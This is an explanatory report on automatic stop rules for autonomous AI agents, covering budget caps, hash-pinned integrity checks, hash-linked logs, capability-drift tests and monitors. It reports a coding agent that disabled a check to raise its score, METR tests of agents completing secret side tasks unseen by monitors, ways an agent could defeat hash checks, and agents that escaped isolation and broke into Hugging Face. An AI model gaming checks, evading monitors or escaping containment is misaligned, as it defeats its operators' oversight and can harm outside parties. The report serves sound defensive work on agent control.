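# Automatic stop rules for autonomous agents: triggers for capability drift, integrity violations and exhausted budgets

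## What an automatic stop rule is

An automatic stop rule halts an AI agent when a measured condition holds, without waiting for a person to notice. An agent here is an AI model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it act over many steps, such as by reading files, running programs, spending money or sending messages. The operator sets the rule before the agent starts. The rule can be as simple as "stop after 25 steps", or it may need statistics, for example to detect that an agent's abilities no longer match those it had at approval.

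An operator might reasonably want to halt an agent when it has used up its resources, when something that had to stay fixed, such as the goal or the test set, has changed, or when its abilities have moved away from those the operator approved. Code can check the first two almost exactly. Most of the difficulty is in detecting the third, which requires an estimate from noisy data.

### The agent's loop and the place of the check

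A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software around the model, runs it in a loop. On each pass, the harness gives the model an observation, such as the task or the output of the last command. The model chooses an action, usually a tool call. The harness carries out the action, then adds what happened and the resources it used to a record that carries over to the next pass.

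This loop is not guaranteed to end. *Configure Stop Policies*, a documentation page for the agent framework Awaken, lists "Run never stops" as a common error, which happens when the developer has registered no stop policy and the model keeps calling tools.

A stop check is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point in the loop. Awaken runs it after each inference step, when the model has produced an output. The harness updates its counters and passes a snapshot of them to every registered policy. Each policy returns "continue" or "stop", and a "stop" ends the loop after the current step. A run can therefore exceed a limit of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) during a step, and the check then prevents the next step.

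The check can also run before the agent acts. In *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, Ma and Wu (2026) built a simulated agent that manages the training of a shirt-folding robot in six stages: it breaks down the goal, chooses data, trains, evaluates, judges and then adjusts its own settings. Before every stage, code compares fingerprints of the human-written policy and the evaluation set with those on record, and a mismatch can block the stage. Plain code, with no language model involved, also determines whether the run ends.

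That last choice matters more than the timing. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. By that standard, an instruction to the agent such as "stop when you have spent $100" is not a stop rule, because it works only if the model complies. In Ma and Wu's design, the model's output cannot write to the policy, though they concede that a process with full access to the file system could still get around their checks.

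### A stop policy as a function

Write the history of a run up to step $t$ as

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_t, a_t, r_t),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observed, $a$ the action it chose and $r$ what the harness recorded about the result. A stop policy is a function that takes this history and returns "continue" or "stop". In practice it is a list of triggers $T_1, \dots, T_m$ joined by a logical OR:

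$$\text{stop at } t \iff T_1(h_t) \lor T_2(h_t) \lor \dots \lor T_m(h_t), \qquad T_i(h_t) = \big[\, s_i(h_t) > c_i \,\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is a signal that the policy computes from the history, and $c_i$ is its threshold. Awaken evaluates its policies in order and stops the run at the first "stop" result, which implements the same OR. The order affects only which reason Awaken records.

Because the triggers are combined with OR, adding one can only make the agent stop in more situations. The policy therefore raises false alarms (halts when nothing relevant has changed) at least as often as its worst trigger does. One badly tuned trigger can make the policy unusable, however good the others are.

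The function takes the whole history, not just the latest step, because some problems don't show in any single step. *The Law of Stop* argues that harm can build up through small shifts in conduct, none of which signals danger on its own, so catching it takes triggers that detect patterns across steps. It cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened.

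Besides its signal and threshold, a trigger needs an action and a reset. Each of the four parts involves decisions that are easy to get wrong, and the source code of Awaken (version 0.4.0 of its runtime) has examples. According to a code comment, the step limit stops the agent when the count "reaches or exceeds" the maximum, but the code uses a strict "greater than", so a limit of 10 lets 11 steps through. The limit on consecutive errors uses "greater than or equal", so a limit of 3 fires on the third error. A limit of zero disables the trigger, contrary to what most people would expect, so a token budget of 0 means no budget limit.

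The action need not be a full halt. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they run, describes a controller that can leave the agent's limits as they are, tighten them, or stop the agent. It stops the agent when further tightening would push a limit below a preset floor and the agent is already at the edge of the region the controller treats as safe. It never loosens limits by itself. Where to set the floor is a judgement call. A floor close to the starting limits leaves little room to tighten, so the controller stops the agent repeatedly, while with a floor far below them the controller may restrict the agent much more than it needs to.

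The reset specifies what must happen before the agent may run again. The signal for Awaken's error trigger resets automatically, since one successful inference sets the streak back to zero. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, a person takes control after a stop. Ma and Wu tested a kill switch in 30 simulated cases. In all 30, training stopped with no further steps charged and resumed only after someone explicitly cleared the switch.

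### From plant trips to tripwires

Industrial plants had automatic stops long before AI agents existed. In a chemical works or a power station, a safety controller "trips" the process, putting it into a safe state, when a measurement such as pressure enters a range that the engineers marked as unsafe. An alarm usually sounds earlier, at a milder level, so that an operator can correct the fault and avoid a trip. Trips interrupt production, so a plant that trips too readily is expensive to run.

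The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using the term "tripwires". A tripwire tests an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if the test finds signs of danger. A chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists three types. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of containment, for example by radio. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final values. Ability tripwires regularly test what the system can do.

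The drift trigger comes directly from Bostrom's ability tripwire. He proposes frequent testing, with a slowdown or pause if the system improves unexpectedly fast or comes close to a dangerous level of competence. IEET's summary keeps the condition on the rate of improvement but changes the pause to a shutdown. The rate condition is easy to miss because Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014), the notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions only that tripwires could test "behavior, ability, or content". A rate trigger needs at least two measurements and is affected by the noise in both, whereas a level trigger compares a single measurement with a fixed threshold.

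Bostrom thought tripwires were most useful during development. He doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, which might subvert any tripwire people could devise. He also noted that even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient developers simply restart the system or patch it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire again.

"Tripwire" has since taken on two meanings. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, a wiki entry on a forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place, stays close to Bostrom's usage and describes a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and shuts the AI down automatically. In policy writing, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the word for a capability that obliges a developer to act. If a model has that capability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay deployment or further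 development. One of Karnofsky's candidates is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This kind of tripwire doesn't stop an agent in the middle of a run, and its threshold is the same for every model. A drift trigger compares an agent with its own earlier self, so it can fire on an agent that is far from reaching any of Karnofsky's thresholds.

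### What an existing framework provides

Awaken ships four stop conditions: a maximum number of steps, a token budget, a time limit and a maximum number of consecutive errors. Capability drift is not among them, and the gap goes deeper than a missing entry in a list. The snapshot that every policy receives has seven fields:

- the number of steps so far
- input tokens
- output tokens
- elapsed time
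- the current streak of errors
- the names of the tools the model last called
- the text of its last response

This snapshot does not record whether the agent succeeded at anything. A developer can write a custom policy, but the framework defines a policy as pure computation on the snapshot, so a custom policy cannot calculate a success rate either. A drift trigger would first need a way to run tests and pass the results to the policy.

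The framework also defines three conditions (stop on a given tool, stop on matching text, stop on a detected loop) but has no working code for them yet. The function that loads stop conditions from a configuration file skips them without an error message, so an operator who asks for loop detection isn't told that it is missing.

One framework is little evidence about others, but research designs show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services, and proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. The contract covers permitted tools, required evidence, independent gates, execution budgets, rollout and rollback duties, and audit. It does not include a baseline measurement of the agent's ability for later comparison. Ma and Wu run a test they call "resource drift",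 but they use the term for a change in the number of graphics processors or in step length when a run resumes. Their system measures performance to decide whether the robot has reached its target, but it compares a single noisy score with the target and makes no allowance for error. They describe its detection of falling performance as heuristic.

### Three triggers on one agent

A recurring example in this report is an invented software-maintenance agent at a mid-sized company. It fixes bugs and updates outdated components in the company's code. It may also revise its own instructions and its skills, which are stored procedures it writes for itself and loads for similar jobs. Before approving the agent, the operator tested it on 200 probe tasks, which it never sees outside the tests so that it cannot write skills tailored to them. It passed 80, which set its baseline at 40%. The operator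 also gave it a budget of $100 a day.

| Trigger | Signal | Threshold | Action | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | dollars spent since midnight | $100 | pause | automatic, at midnight |
| Integrity | protected files whose fingerprint differs from the record | more than 0 | halt | a person investigates and restores the files |
| Drift | pass rate on probe tasks, compared with 40% | a margin the operator must choose | halt, or tighter permissions | the operator retests the agent and approves a new baseline |

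The budget trigger is a counter. If the meter works, spending $101 against a $100 limit sets it off without any need for judgment. The integrity trigger is a yes-or-no check of whether the file that holds the probe tasks matches its recorded fingerprint.

The integrity and budget triggers are not enough for this agent. The operator allows it to rewrite its skills, so the skills cannot go on the list of protected files, and the integrity trigger won't fire when they change. Some bad rewrites will show up in the spending. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes how a retry habit that made sense in one place can turn into a general rule and make the agent call paid services in a loop. (The survey also found no direct tests, in the work it reviewed, of how well such agents recover from exhausting their resources.) But a rewrite that makes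 the agent much better at finding security holes, or worse at checking its own patches, may add no spending and touch no protected file, so only a test of ability would detect it.

And a test of ability gives a noisy answer. Suppose nothing about the agent has changed, and treat each of the 200 tasks as an independent trial with a 40% chance of success. The number of passes then has a standard deviation of

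$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 6.9,$$

so about 95 times in 100 a repeat of the test will give something between 67 and 93 passes, which is anywhere from 33.5% to 46.5%. An operator who decides to halt the agent whenever its score moves more than five percentage points from the baseline will halt an unchanged agent in about 13% of tests. With one test a day that is a false alarm roughly every eight days. The same rule is poor at its real job too: if the agent's true pass rate has risen to 45%, a single test will miss the rise about half the time.

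These figures are somewhat pessimistic if the operator reuses the same 200 tasks, because the agent will nearly always pass some and nearly always fail others, so its score will vary less between rounds. But the 40% baseline comes from a single test, and a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 47% could easily have produced it. The tests also cost money. If each attempt at a probe task costs 25 cents, a full round costs $50, half the agent's daily spending limit.

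## Stopping when a budget runs out

A budget trigger is a simple counter, but developers still get it wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public issue reports on 21 agent frameworks and related projects. The full collection has 110 reports, including feature requests and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. The most common cause across all 110 is the retry loop (27 reports), in which an agent keeps repeating a failing call, paying each time, with no limit on the total. The most expensive incident cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for words such as "budget" and "runaway", so the collection shows that overruns recur across projects but not how often they happen. The count of 27 is also approximate, because two raters agreed only moderately about causes.

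### What the meter counts and who holds it

A budget can limit money, tokens, steps, tool calls or time. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each resource its own limit and ends the run when any one runs out. Separate limits make sense because an agent can use up one resource without using another. For example, an agent waiting for a stuck program uses time but no tokens. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs, also meters processor time, peak memory and bytes read and written.

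Token counts can miss the hidden text that reasoning models produce before they answer. Providers bill for this text, but the usual limit on output length does not cap it. Khan reports that initial allowances for it were wrong by a factor of ten before tuning, and recommends relying first on the provider's controls for such models.

The meter can sit in the agent's harness, in a proxy server that relays all model calls, or with the provider that sends the bill. A harness can count usage by every tool and subagent, but any code that contacts the provider directly bypasses it. The customer's code can't bypass a provider's meter, but that meter covers only the provider's own charges. Khan gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock service, which can cut off a session at a spending cap but can't divide the cap among the agents in the session or add up spending across providers. An operator therefore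 has reason to use both a harness meter and a provider meter, with the provider's cap set a little higher as a backstop.

Bills arrive too late to be used to enforce a budget. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls for detecting runaway agents within minutes because billing data can take days to reveal them. Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand story about a team whose agents spent eleven days stuck asking each other for clarification. The team had set no cap and learned of the loop from a $47,000 invoice.

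### When the harness records a charge

The simplest harness checks the total number of tokens used after each step. As Ye and Tan point out, nobody knows how many tokens a model call will use until it returns, so this check can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

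The harness can avoid the overshoot by reserving money before each call. It calculates the most the call could cost, then sets that amount aside or, if it exceeds the remaining budget, refuses the call. When the call returns, the harness records the actual charge and releases the rest. Khan built a small library that does this. Under a tight cap, all 30 runs overspent without the library and none of 30 did with it. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well for a single agent, so the improvement came from reserving the money, not from the library's more elaborate machinery.

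Reservation wastes some of the budget because the estimate has to err on the high side. Khan's default estimate is four to six times the actual cost. A call that will cost 50 cents ties up $2 to $3, so the harness may refuse it even when $1.90 remains. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brings the estimate close to the true cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

Some calls end without a clear outcome, for instance when the connection drops. *Agent libOS* releases the reserved budget if the call certainly never started, and counts the maximum as used if it is unclear whether the call started. It also counts each process's usage against every process above it, so a subagent's usage reduces its parent's remaining budget. These measures can't reverse an action, so an email the agent has sent stays sent even if the accounting then fails.

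### Why a budget ends a run, and when it doesn't

Suppose that every action costs at least $\kappa > 0$, that the budget $b$ is never refilled, and that the harness refuses any action that would take the total above $b$. Let $c_i$ be the cost of action $i$. After $n$ actions,

$$n\kappa \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \;\le\; b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le \frac{b}{\kappa}.$$

The first inequality holds because each action costs at least $\kappa$, and the second because the harness blocks any action that would violate it. If the harness checks only after each action, the agent can take one extra action. For the maintenance agent, with a $100 budget and a cheapest action of one cent, the bound is 10,000 actions. The proof relies heavily on assumptions about the accounting, but it needs none about the agent's goals or competence, so it covers confused and clever agents alike.

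Without the minimum cost $\kappa$, a budget may never stop a run. If successive actions cost $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, the total never reaches $100 and the run never ends. More realistically, an agent might keep repeating an action that costs nothing, such as rereading a local file or checking every second whether a job has finished. A step limit fixes this because it effectively charges one unit for every action. The bound limits the number of actions, not how long each one takes, so stopping a single action that hangs forever requires a time limit.

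Refills also remove the limit on an agent's total work. The maintenance agent's budget resets at midnight, so the agent can take 10,000 actions a day indefinitely. A prepaid account that refills automatically has the same effect. An operator who wants the work to end at some point needs a second cap that covers the whole run.

An agent may also spend resources that the operator's meter doesn't count. A subagent may run as a separate process with its own counter, or the agent may spend on someone else's account by using another team's access key or starting jobs on shared servers that a different department pays for. In both cases, the recorded total stays within budget but no longer reflects what the agent is consuming.

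### Counting unfinished work

Even when the meter covers every subagent, the recorded total lags behind the money already committed. The harness should therefore enforce

$$S_t + F_t \le b,$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of settled charges and $F_t$ is the most that work in flight, started but not yet settled, could still cost.

If the maintenance agent runs ten subagents, each with up to $2 of work outstanding, then $F_t$ can be $20, and new work must stop when settled charges reach $80. A harness that compares only settled charges with the $100 cap will keep starting work until those charges reach $100, and can finish the day at nearly $120.

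The $80 limit loosens if outstanding jobs cost less than the full $2. If one of the ten jobs settles at 50 cents, then $S_t$ is $80.50 and $F_t$ is $18, which leaves room for a new job of up to $1.50. If it settles at $2, no replacement fits, and the number of active subagents falls as the others finish.

The harness also has to check the budget and reserve money for a job in one indivisible operation. Otherwise ten subagents can all read "$5 left" at once, each conclude that a $2 job fits, and together commit $20. Khan found this pattern of parallel delegation in 11 of the 110 reports and reproduced it. An unprotected counter overspent in all 30 trials, while three protected designs, including a counter with a lock, never overspent.

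Limiting each subagent separately isn't enough either. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, note that if a parent has $100 left and each child's cap is "no more than the parent has left", ten children can receive $100 each. They require the children's budgets, plus whatever the parent keeps, to total no more than the parent had left. Ye and Tan impose the same rule and report no violations in 50 trials. But the rule limits the budgets handed out, not the tokens used, and the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was in one of those trials.

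### GuardrailLoop: a budget under stress

Ma and Wu ran the most systematic test of this accounting with GuardrailLoop, a simulated robot trainer whose budget is measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). The agent may choose tasks and training data, and each round it may pick up to two improvements from a fixed catalogue. Ordinary code determines what each improvement does.

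A full training round consists of 16 steps at one GPU-hour each, followed by a test of the robot that costs 0.2. Before training, the harness sets aside the price of the test, so that the run can't spend its last hours on a robot that nobody evaluates. If the run has already used $H$ of a budget $B$, the test costs $e$ and a step costs $r$, the number of further steps it may take is

$$n_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{B - H - e}{r} \right\rfloor .$$

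With a budget of 20, the first round and its test use 16.2 GPU-hours. The formula then allows $\lfloor (20 - 16.2 - 0.2)/1 \rfloor = 3$ more steps, and after a second test the total is 19.4, which is exactly the average that Ma and Wu report. They ran 50 simulations at each of four budgets:

| Budget (GPU-hours) | Average spent | Runs that reached the 95% target | Average true success rate of the robot |
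|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.4 | 0 of 50 | 61.6% |
| 40 | 39.6 | 0 of 50 | 70.8% |
| 80 | 80.0 | 0 of 50 | 92.0% |
| 160 | 103.0 | 50 of 50 | 95.8% |

An automated check compared the sum of settled and in-flight charges with the budget at every log entry, because a run can exceed its budget partway through and still end with a correct total. Across all 200 runs, the largest excess was about $10^{-14}$ GPU-hours, which is rounding error.

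In a harder test, Ma and Wu changed how much compute each step used partway through a run. In 40 runs with a budget of 20, they crashed the system after the first step and resumed it with different hardware or step lengths. A step twice as long on eight processors uses four GPU-hours instead of one, so a harness that still counted in old steps would far exceed its budget. GuardrailLoop used the recorded usage to recalculate how many more steps would fit within the budget. All 40 runs stayed within budget and completed their tests.

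They also injected 240 crashes, at 24 points in the loop for each of ten random seeds. Every run recovered the same decision, saved robots and compute total as an uninterrupted run, but only 210 preserved the same execution trace. In the other 30, the crash came after the planner had returned its answer but before the harness had saved it, so the restarted run called the planner again. The repeat was harmless because the planner is a free table of rules that always gives the same answer. A second call to a commercial model would cost money and might return a different plan.

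Ma and Wu show that better logging in the harness can't remove this problem. After such a crash, the log looks the same whether or not the outside action happened. Retrying may perform it twice, and not retrying may leave it undone. Solving this requires support from the outside service, for example detecting and ignoring repeated requests.

The stopping tests sent the 30 kill requests at the first, fifth and twelfth training steps. Of the 80 integrity trials, 70 corrupted a file or log entry, and the harness did not continue in any of those 70. The other ten left a half-written final log entry, which the harness removed before resuming correctly. The harness also rejected all 176 planner outputs that would have exceeded the planner's authority, for instance by writing to protected fields such as the budget.

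These results show that the code follows its specification in the cases Ma and Wu listed, but they don't give a failure rate. The tests used simulated compute and no language model, and they checked the log only against itself, not against an independent meter. In a real system, a power cut between doing the work and recording it could make the run use compute twice while the log shows one charge. The argument for the step formula also depends on no other work starting at the same time without a reservation, so the tests don't cover the ten-subagent case.

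### Where to set the cap

GuardrailLoop's budget runs show that a low cap can stop a run before it succeeds. With a cap of 160 GPU-hours, every run reached the target, using 103 GPU-hours on average, but none had reached it by 80. Halving the cap would have saved about 23 GPU-hours per run but produced no robot that met the target.

Ye and Tan compared capped and uncapped agents on 70 programming problems. The capped agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular updates on what remained. The uncapped agents had no token limit and up to six rounds. The capped agents used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461, compared with 34,606), and their success rate was 52.9%, compared with 60.0% for the uncapped agents. The difference in success, about five problems, is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

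The token cap did not cause the saving. The variance that Ye and Tan report for the capped group, 10.1 million, is too small for any of the 70 runs to have reached 50,000 tokens, so the cap never stopped a run. The saving must have come from the shorter round limit, the updates, or both.

A sensible starting point for a spending cap is the cost of tasks that the agent completes successfully. If 95 of 100 successful repairs by the maintenance agent cost less than $4, a cap of $4 per repair stops about one good repair in twenty and limits a runaway loop to 4% of the daily budget. AWS recommends caps per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, because with only a daily cap, one bad repair could use up the whole day's budget.

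The operator also has to decide which budget covers the drift tests. If the $50 for a round of probe tasks comes out of the same $100, heavy use in the morning can leave too little to run them. A separate allowance avoids that. Changing the cap can also change what the agent counts as able to do, because *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) defines capability relative to a budget, and a larger budget can only add to it.

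### Warnings and saved work

A hard stop can destroy value. An agent that has spent $100 on research and is about to write its report leaves nothing behind if the harness halts it there. Tripathi and colleagues measure this with the zero-artifact exhaustion rate:

$$\frac{\text{runs that exhaust the budget and leave no durable output}}{\text{runs that exhaust the budget}}.$$

With a spending cap alone, 18 of 44 runs that exhausted their budget (41%) left no durable output, such as a draft, a file, a ticket or a checkpoint from which a later run can resume. Under a system that forces the agent to save, the rate was 0 of 44. That system lets the agent work freely until it reaches a first spending threshold. If the agent has saved nothing by then, the system redirects it towards producing a durable output, and past a second threshold it permits no other kind of action. In one test case, an agent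 that has spent $7 of $10 and saved nothing may not continue its research.

A stricter version reserves the cost of saving from the start. If the maintenance agent needs $5 to write up a half-finished repair, the condition becomes $S_t + F_t + 5 \le 100$, and with ten subagents, new work stops when settled spending reaches $75. The zero is limited evidence, because the measurement did not check the quality of the saved output, and Tripathi and colleagues concede that it doesn't establish that a later run could resume from that output.

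Warnings give the agent time to finish in an orderly way. Ye and Tan suggest one when the agent has used 80% of whichever resource is closest to its limit. The calculation should include work that is still running. If it counted only settled charges, the agent with ten subagents would get its warning at $80, which is also when new work has to stop.

An agent may exceed its budget despite a warning. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt. The harness can also slow the agent down gradually, which AWS prefers to a sudden shutdown because the agent continues to complete tasks at a lower rate.

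### Stopping when progress stops

An agent can waste money long before it reaches any cap. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried to detect this in a loop where one model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. After each draft, a small local model converts the text into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between consecutive drafts $e_{t-1}$ and $e_t$ is

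$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}).$$

The loop ends when the distance $d_t$ stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row or after six rounds, whichever comes first. Shrivastava's proof that the loop always ends relies entirely on the six-round limit. Distances fell on average, but only about 5% of runs showed a steady decline, so the distance rule alone doesn't guarantee that the loop will end.

On 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. Quality, which another model scored from 0 to 1, changed by a negligible 0.004. A version that also ran the scoring model after every round stopped sooner but used 129% more tokens than the six-round loop, because scoring used more tokens than the skipped rounds would have.

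The plain counter did even better, saving 53% at the same quality when it stopped after three rounds and 86% with a slightly higher score when it stopped after one. The questions have short answers that rarely benefit from revision, so longer tasks might favour the distance rule. But an operator should try a lower step limit before building anything more complex. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of stagnation, because an agent can change its output a lot by rewording a wrong answer and barely change it by fixing a single wrong digit.

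### What spending cannot show

Even a perfectly metered budget limits only how much an agent does, not how much harm each action can cause. If the budget allows $N$ actions and the worst single action does harm $h$, the total harm can be as large as $Nh$. *Agent libOS* separates budgets from permissions, so a budget limits how much permitted work may run but never grants permission for any of it.

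An exhausted budget is also weak evidence of the cause. When Ma and Wu barred their agent from choosing improvements, all 50 runs used up the full 160 GPU-hours without reaching the target. The agent lacked a way to improve fast enough, but nothing had malfunctioned or broken a rule. An agent can also commit a serious violation while using very little of its budget. For example, a maintenance agent might spend one cent of its $100 publishing the company's private signing key.

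## Stopping on an integrity violation

An agent that spends one cent to publish a signing key will never trip a budget trigger, so the operator needs a trigger that fires on the act itself. Before the run, the operator has to list the items the agent may not alter and the boundaries it may not cross. An integrity violation is any unauthorised change to a listed item or any breach of a listed boundary.

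### What has to stay fixed

| Fixed item | Check that detects a change |
|---|---|
| Goal | compare a fingerprint of the task description with the one on record |
| Stop policy | fingerprint its code and settings, including the settings that switch monitoring on |
| Evaluation set and grader | fingerprint the test questions and the grading code; if a model does the grading, also record its exact version and prompt |
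| Log | recompute the chain of fingerprints that links the entries, and compare the last one with a copy held elsewhere |
| Permissions | compare the agent's current permissions with the approved list, and each tool call with that list before it runs |
| Network boundary | compare every outgoing connection with the allowed destinations, on a machine the agent doesn't control |

Ma and Wu freeze a longer list for their simulated robot trainer, including the target score, the budget, the permitted tasks, the thresholds for releasing a robot and the random seed. The operator may still change the number of processors or the length of a step when a run resumes, because neither affects what counts as success. The same test is usable for other agents. An item belongs on the list if changing it could make a failed run look successful or let the agent do something the operator never allowed.

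For the maintenance agent, this puts the probe tasks, the grading code, the $100 limit and the list of code repositories on the list.

### Pinning a file with a hash

The fingerprint is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Hash pinning uses these properties in four steps:

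1. Before the run, the operator computes the hash of the approved file.
2. The operator stores that hash where the agent cannot write.
3. The harness recomputes the file's hash at fixed points, for example before every test.
4. If the two hashes differ, the harness halts the run.

A stop rule that compares a file against a stored hash is unreliable if the agent can write to both, because the agent can edit the file and then update the hash to match.

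The harness can also miss a change made between checking the probe tasks and grading. If it checks at noon and grades at 12:05, the agent can change the file in between and restore it before the next check. The harness can prevent this by reading the file once and using that copy for both the hash and the grading.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the operator approved. If 20 of the 200 probe tasks were broken when the operator approved the file, the hash will still match.

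### Linking the entries of a log

Pinning works for a file that should never change, but a log has to grow. A hash-linked log handles this by storing a hash with each entry, computed from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the maintenance agent makes three payments, of $12, $30 and $5, and the harness links them with the function

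$$H(h, e) = (31h + 7e) \bmod 997, \qquad h_0 = 1,$$

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. (This function is far too simple to be secure, but anyone can check it by hand.) The first hash is $31 \times 1 + 7 \times 12 = 115$. The second is the remainder of $31 \times 115 + 7 \times 30 = 3775$, which is 784, and the third works out at 411.

Now suppose someone changes the second payment from $30 to $3 to hide the spending:

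| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 115 | $12 | 115 |
| 2 | $30 | 784 | $3 | 595 |
| 3 | $5 | 411 | $5 | 534 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the check computes 595 for the second entry, finds 784 in the log and halts the run. Replacing 784 with 595 moves the mismatch to the third entry, where the check now computes 534 and finds 411. But if the forger replaces that hash as well, the log is consistent again, and the change can't be detected from the log alone.

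The hash chain gives evidence of tampering but doesn't prevent it, and anyone who can rewrite and re-hash the whole log can remove that evidence. Ma and Wu describe their own log as "tamper evidence, not tamper proof" for this reason. Their chain is unsigned, and no copy of its hashes exists outside the system. In tests, their harness refused to continue after file or log corruption, but those tests covered only local damage.

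Keeping a copy of the latest hash on a separate machine fixes most of this. If that machine holds the number 411, a forged log that ends in 534 fails the comparison. The comparison also detects when someone deletes the last payment, even though the remaining links in the shorter log all match. Entries added since the last copy have no outside protection, so if the harness sends a copy every 100 entries, up to 99 can be unprotected.

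Even a protected log can contain false entries, because the chain protects an entry only after the harness writes it. The harness should therefore record the command it ran and the result it received, rather than rely on the agent's account of either.

### Exact checks and judged checks

Comparing hashes and checking whether a tool call is on the permitted list are both exact tests. Their code can contain bugs, but they have no statistical error rate.

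Filters for protected fields need careful writing. Ma and Wu tested whether their planner could get a protected field, such as the budget, past a filter by changing the capitalization of its name or nesting it inside other fields. They tried 19 protected names in three capitalization styles at three nesting depths, which accounts for 171 of their 176 test cases.

The main weakness of an exact check is that it usually establishes less than the operator wants to know. Checking an agent's activity against a list of permitted services, for example, does not detect misuse of a service on the list. To decide whether the maintenance agent passed its tests honestly, a person or an automated reviewer has to read what it did and judge it.

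That judged check is a classifier, usually another language model, and it both misses violations and raises false alarms. Suppose the agent carries out 1,000 repairs and cheats on five, and the judge catches 90% of cheating but also flags 2% of honest repairs. It will raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five is real. An operator could reasonably let a hash mismatch halt the agent but have the judge only pause it until a person has reviewed the alarm.

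The line between an integrity violation and legitimate work is also often unclear. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, discussed below, that hidden shortcuts can be what a developer wants from an agent, which makes the line hard to draw in training. Careful reviewers might disagree about whether copying an answer from a project's version history is cheating or good research.

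In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how often such judges miss things. Agents had to complete a secret side task during a run while a second model watched for suspicious behaviour. The main result is the "percent uncaught", the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it. This share varied between pairs of agent and monitor, and it depends on the skill of both. If an agent completes the side task in 40% of runs and goes uncaught in 10%, the monitor missed a quarter of the successes. A less skilled agent would lower the 10% even if the monitor did not improve.

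METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's. If an operator upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor, the miss rate measured before the upgrade probably no longer applies.

### Failing closed

A check can also return no result, for instance because the server that holds the recorded hashes is down. A system that fails open treats this as a pass and lets the agent continue. A system that fails closed treats it as a violation and halts the agent. Integrity checks should fail closed, because otherwise breaking a check is enough to get past it.

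The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Ma and Wu cite as related work, is an example. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built this coding agent in 2025 to rewrite its own code and keep the versions that scored well on tests. In one experiment they wanted it to stop claiming that it had used tools when it hadn't, and an automatic check scored each version on this. One version raised its score by disabling the check without fixing the fault. It left the grading code unchanged and altered its own code so that the evidence the check relied on no longer appeared. The check scored the absence of evidence as success.

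A pinned hash of the grader would have matched throughout. A grader that failed closed would have given that version no credit, because the evidence that an honest run always leaves behind was missing.

The price of failing closed is that harmless faults also halt the run. Some common ones are:

- a network outage that cuts the harness off from the recorded hashes
- a power cut that leaves a log entry half written
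- a text editor that changes the line endings in a pinned file
- a colleague who corrects a typo in a probe task and forgets to update its hash

False alarms add up. If the harness runs six checks before each of 100 steps a day, and each check fails for no good reason once in 10,000 times, the agent will halt about once every 17 days. Repeating a failed check before halting prevents most halts caused by momentary faults, but not those caused by outages that last for hours. Repeating the check is safe as long as the agent can't act in the meantime.

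An operator can also exempt a fault whose cause is unmistakable, as Ma and Wu do for a half-written final log entry. A forger could imitate any exempted fault, so the list of exemptions should be short.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they escaped both restrictions.

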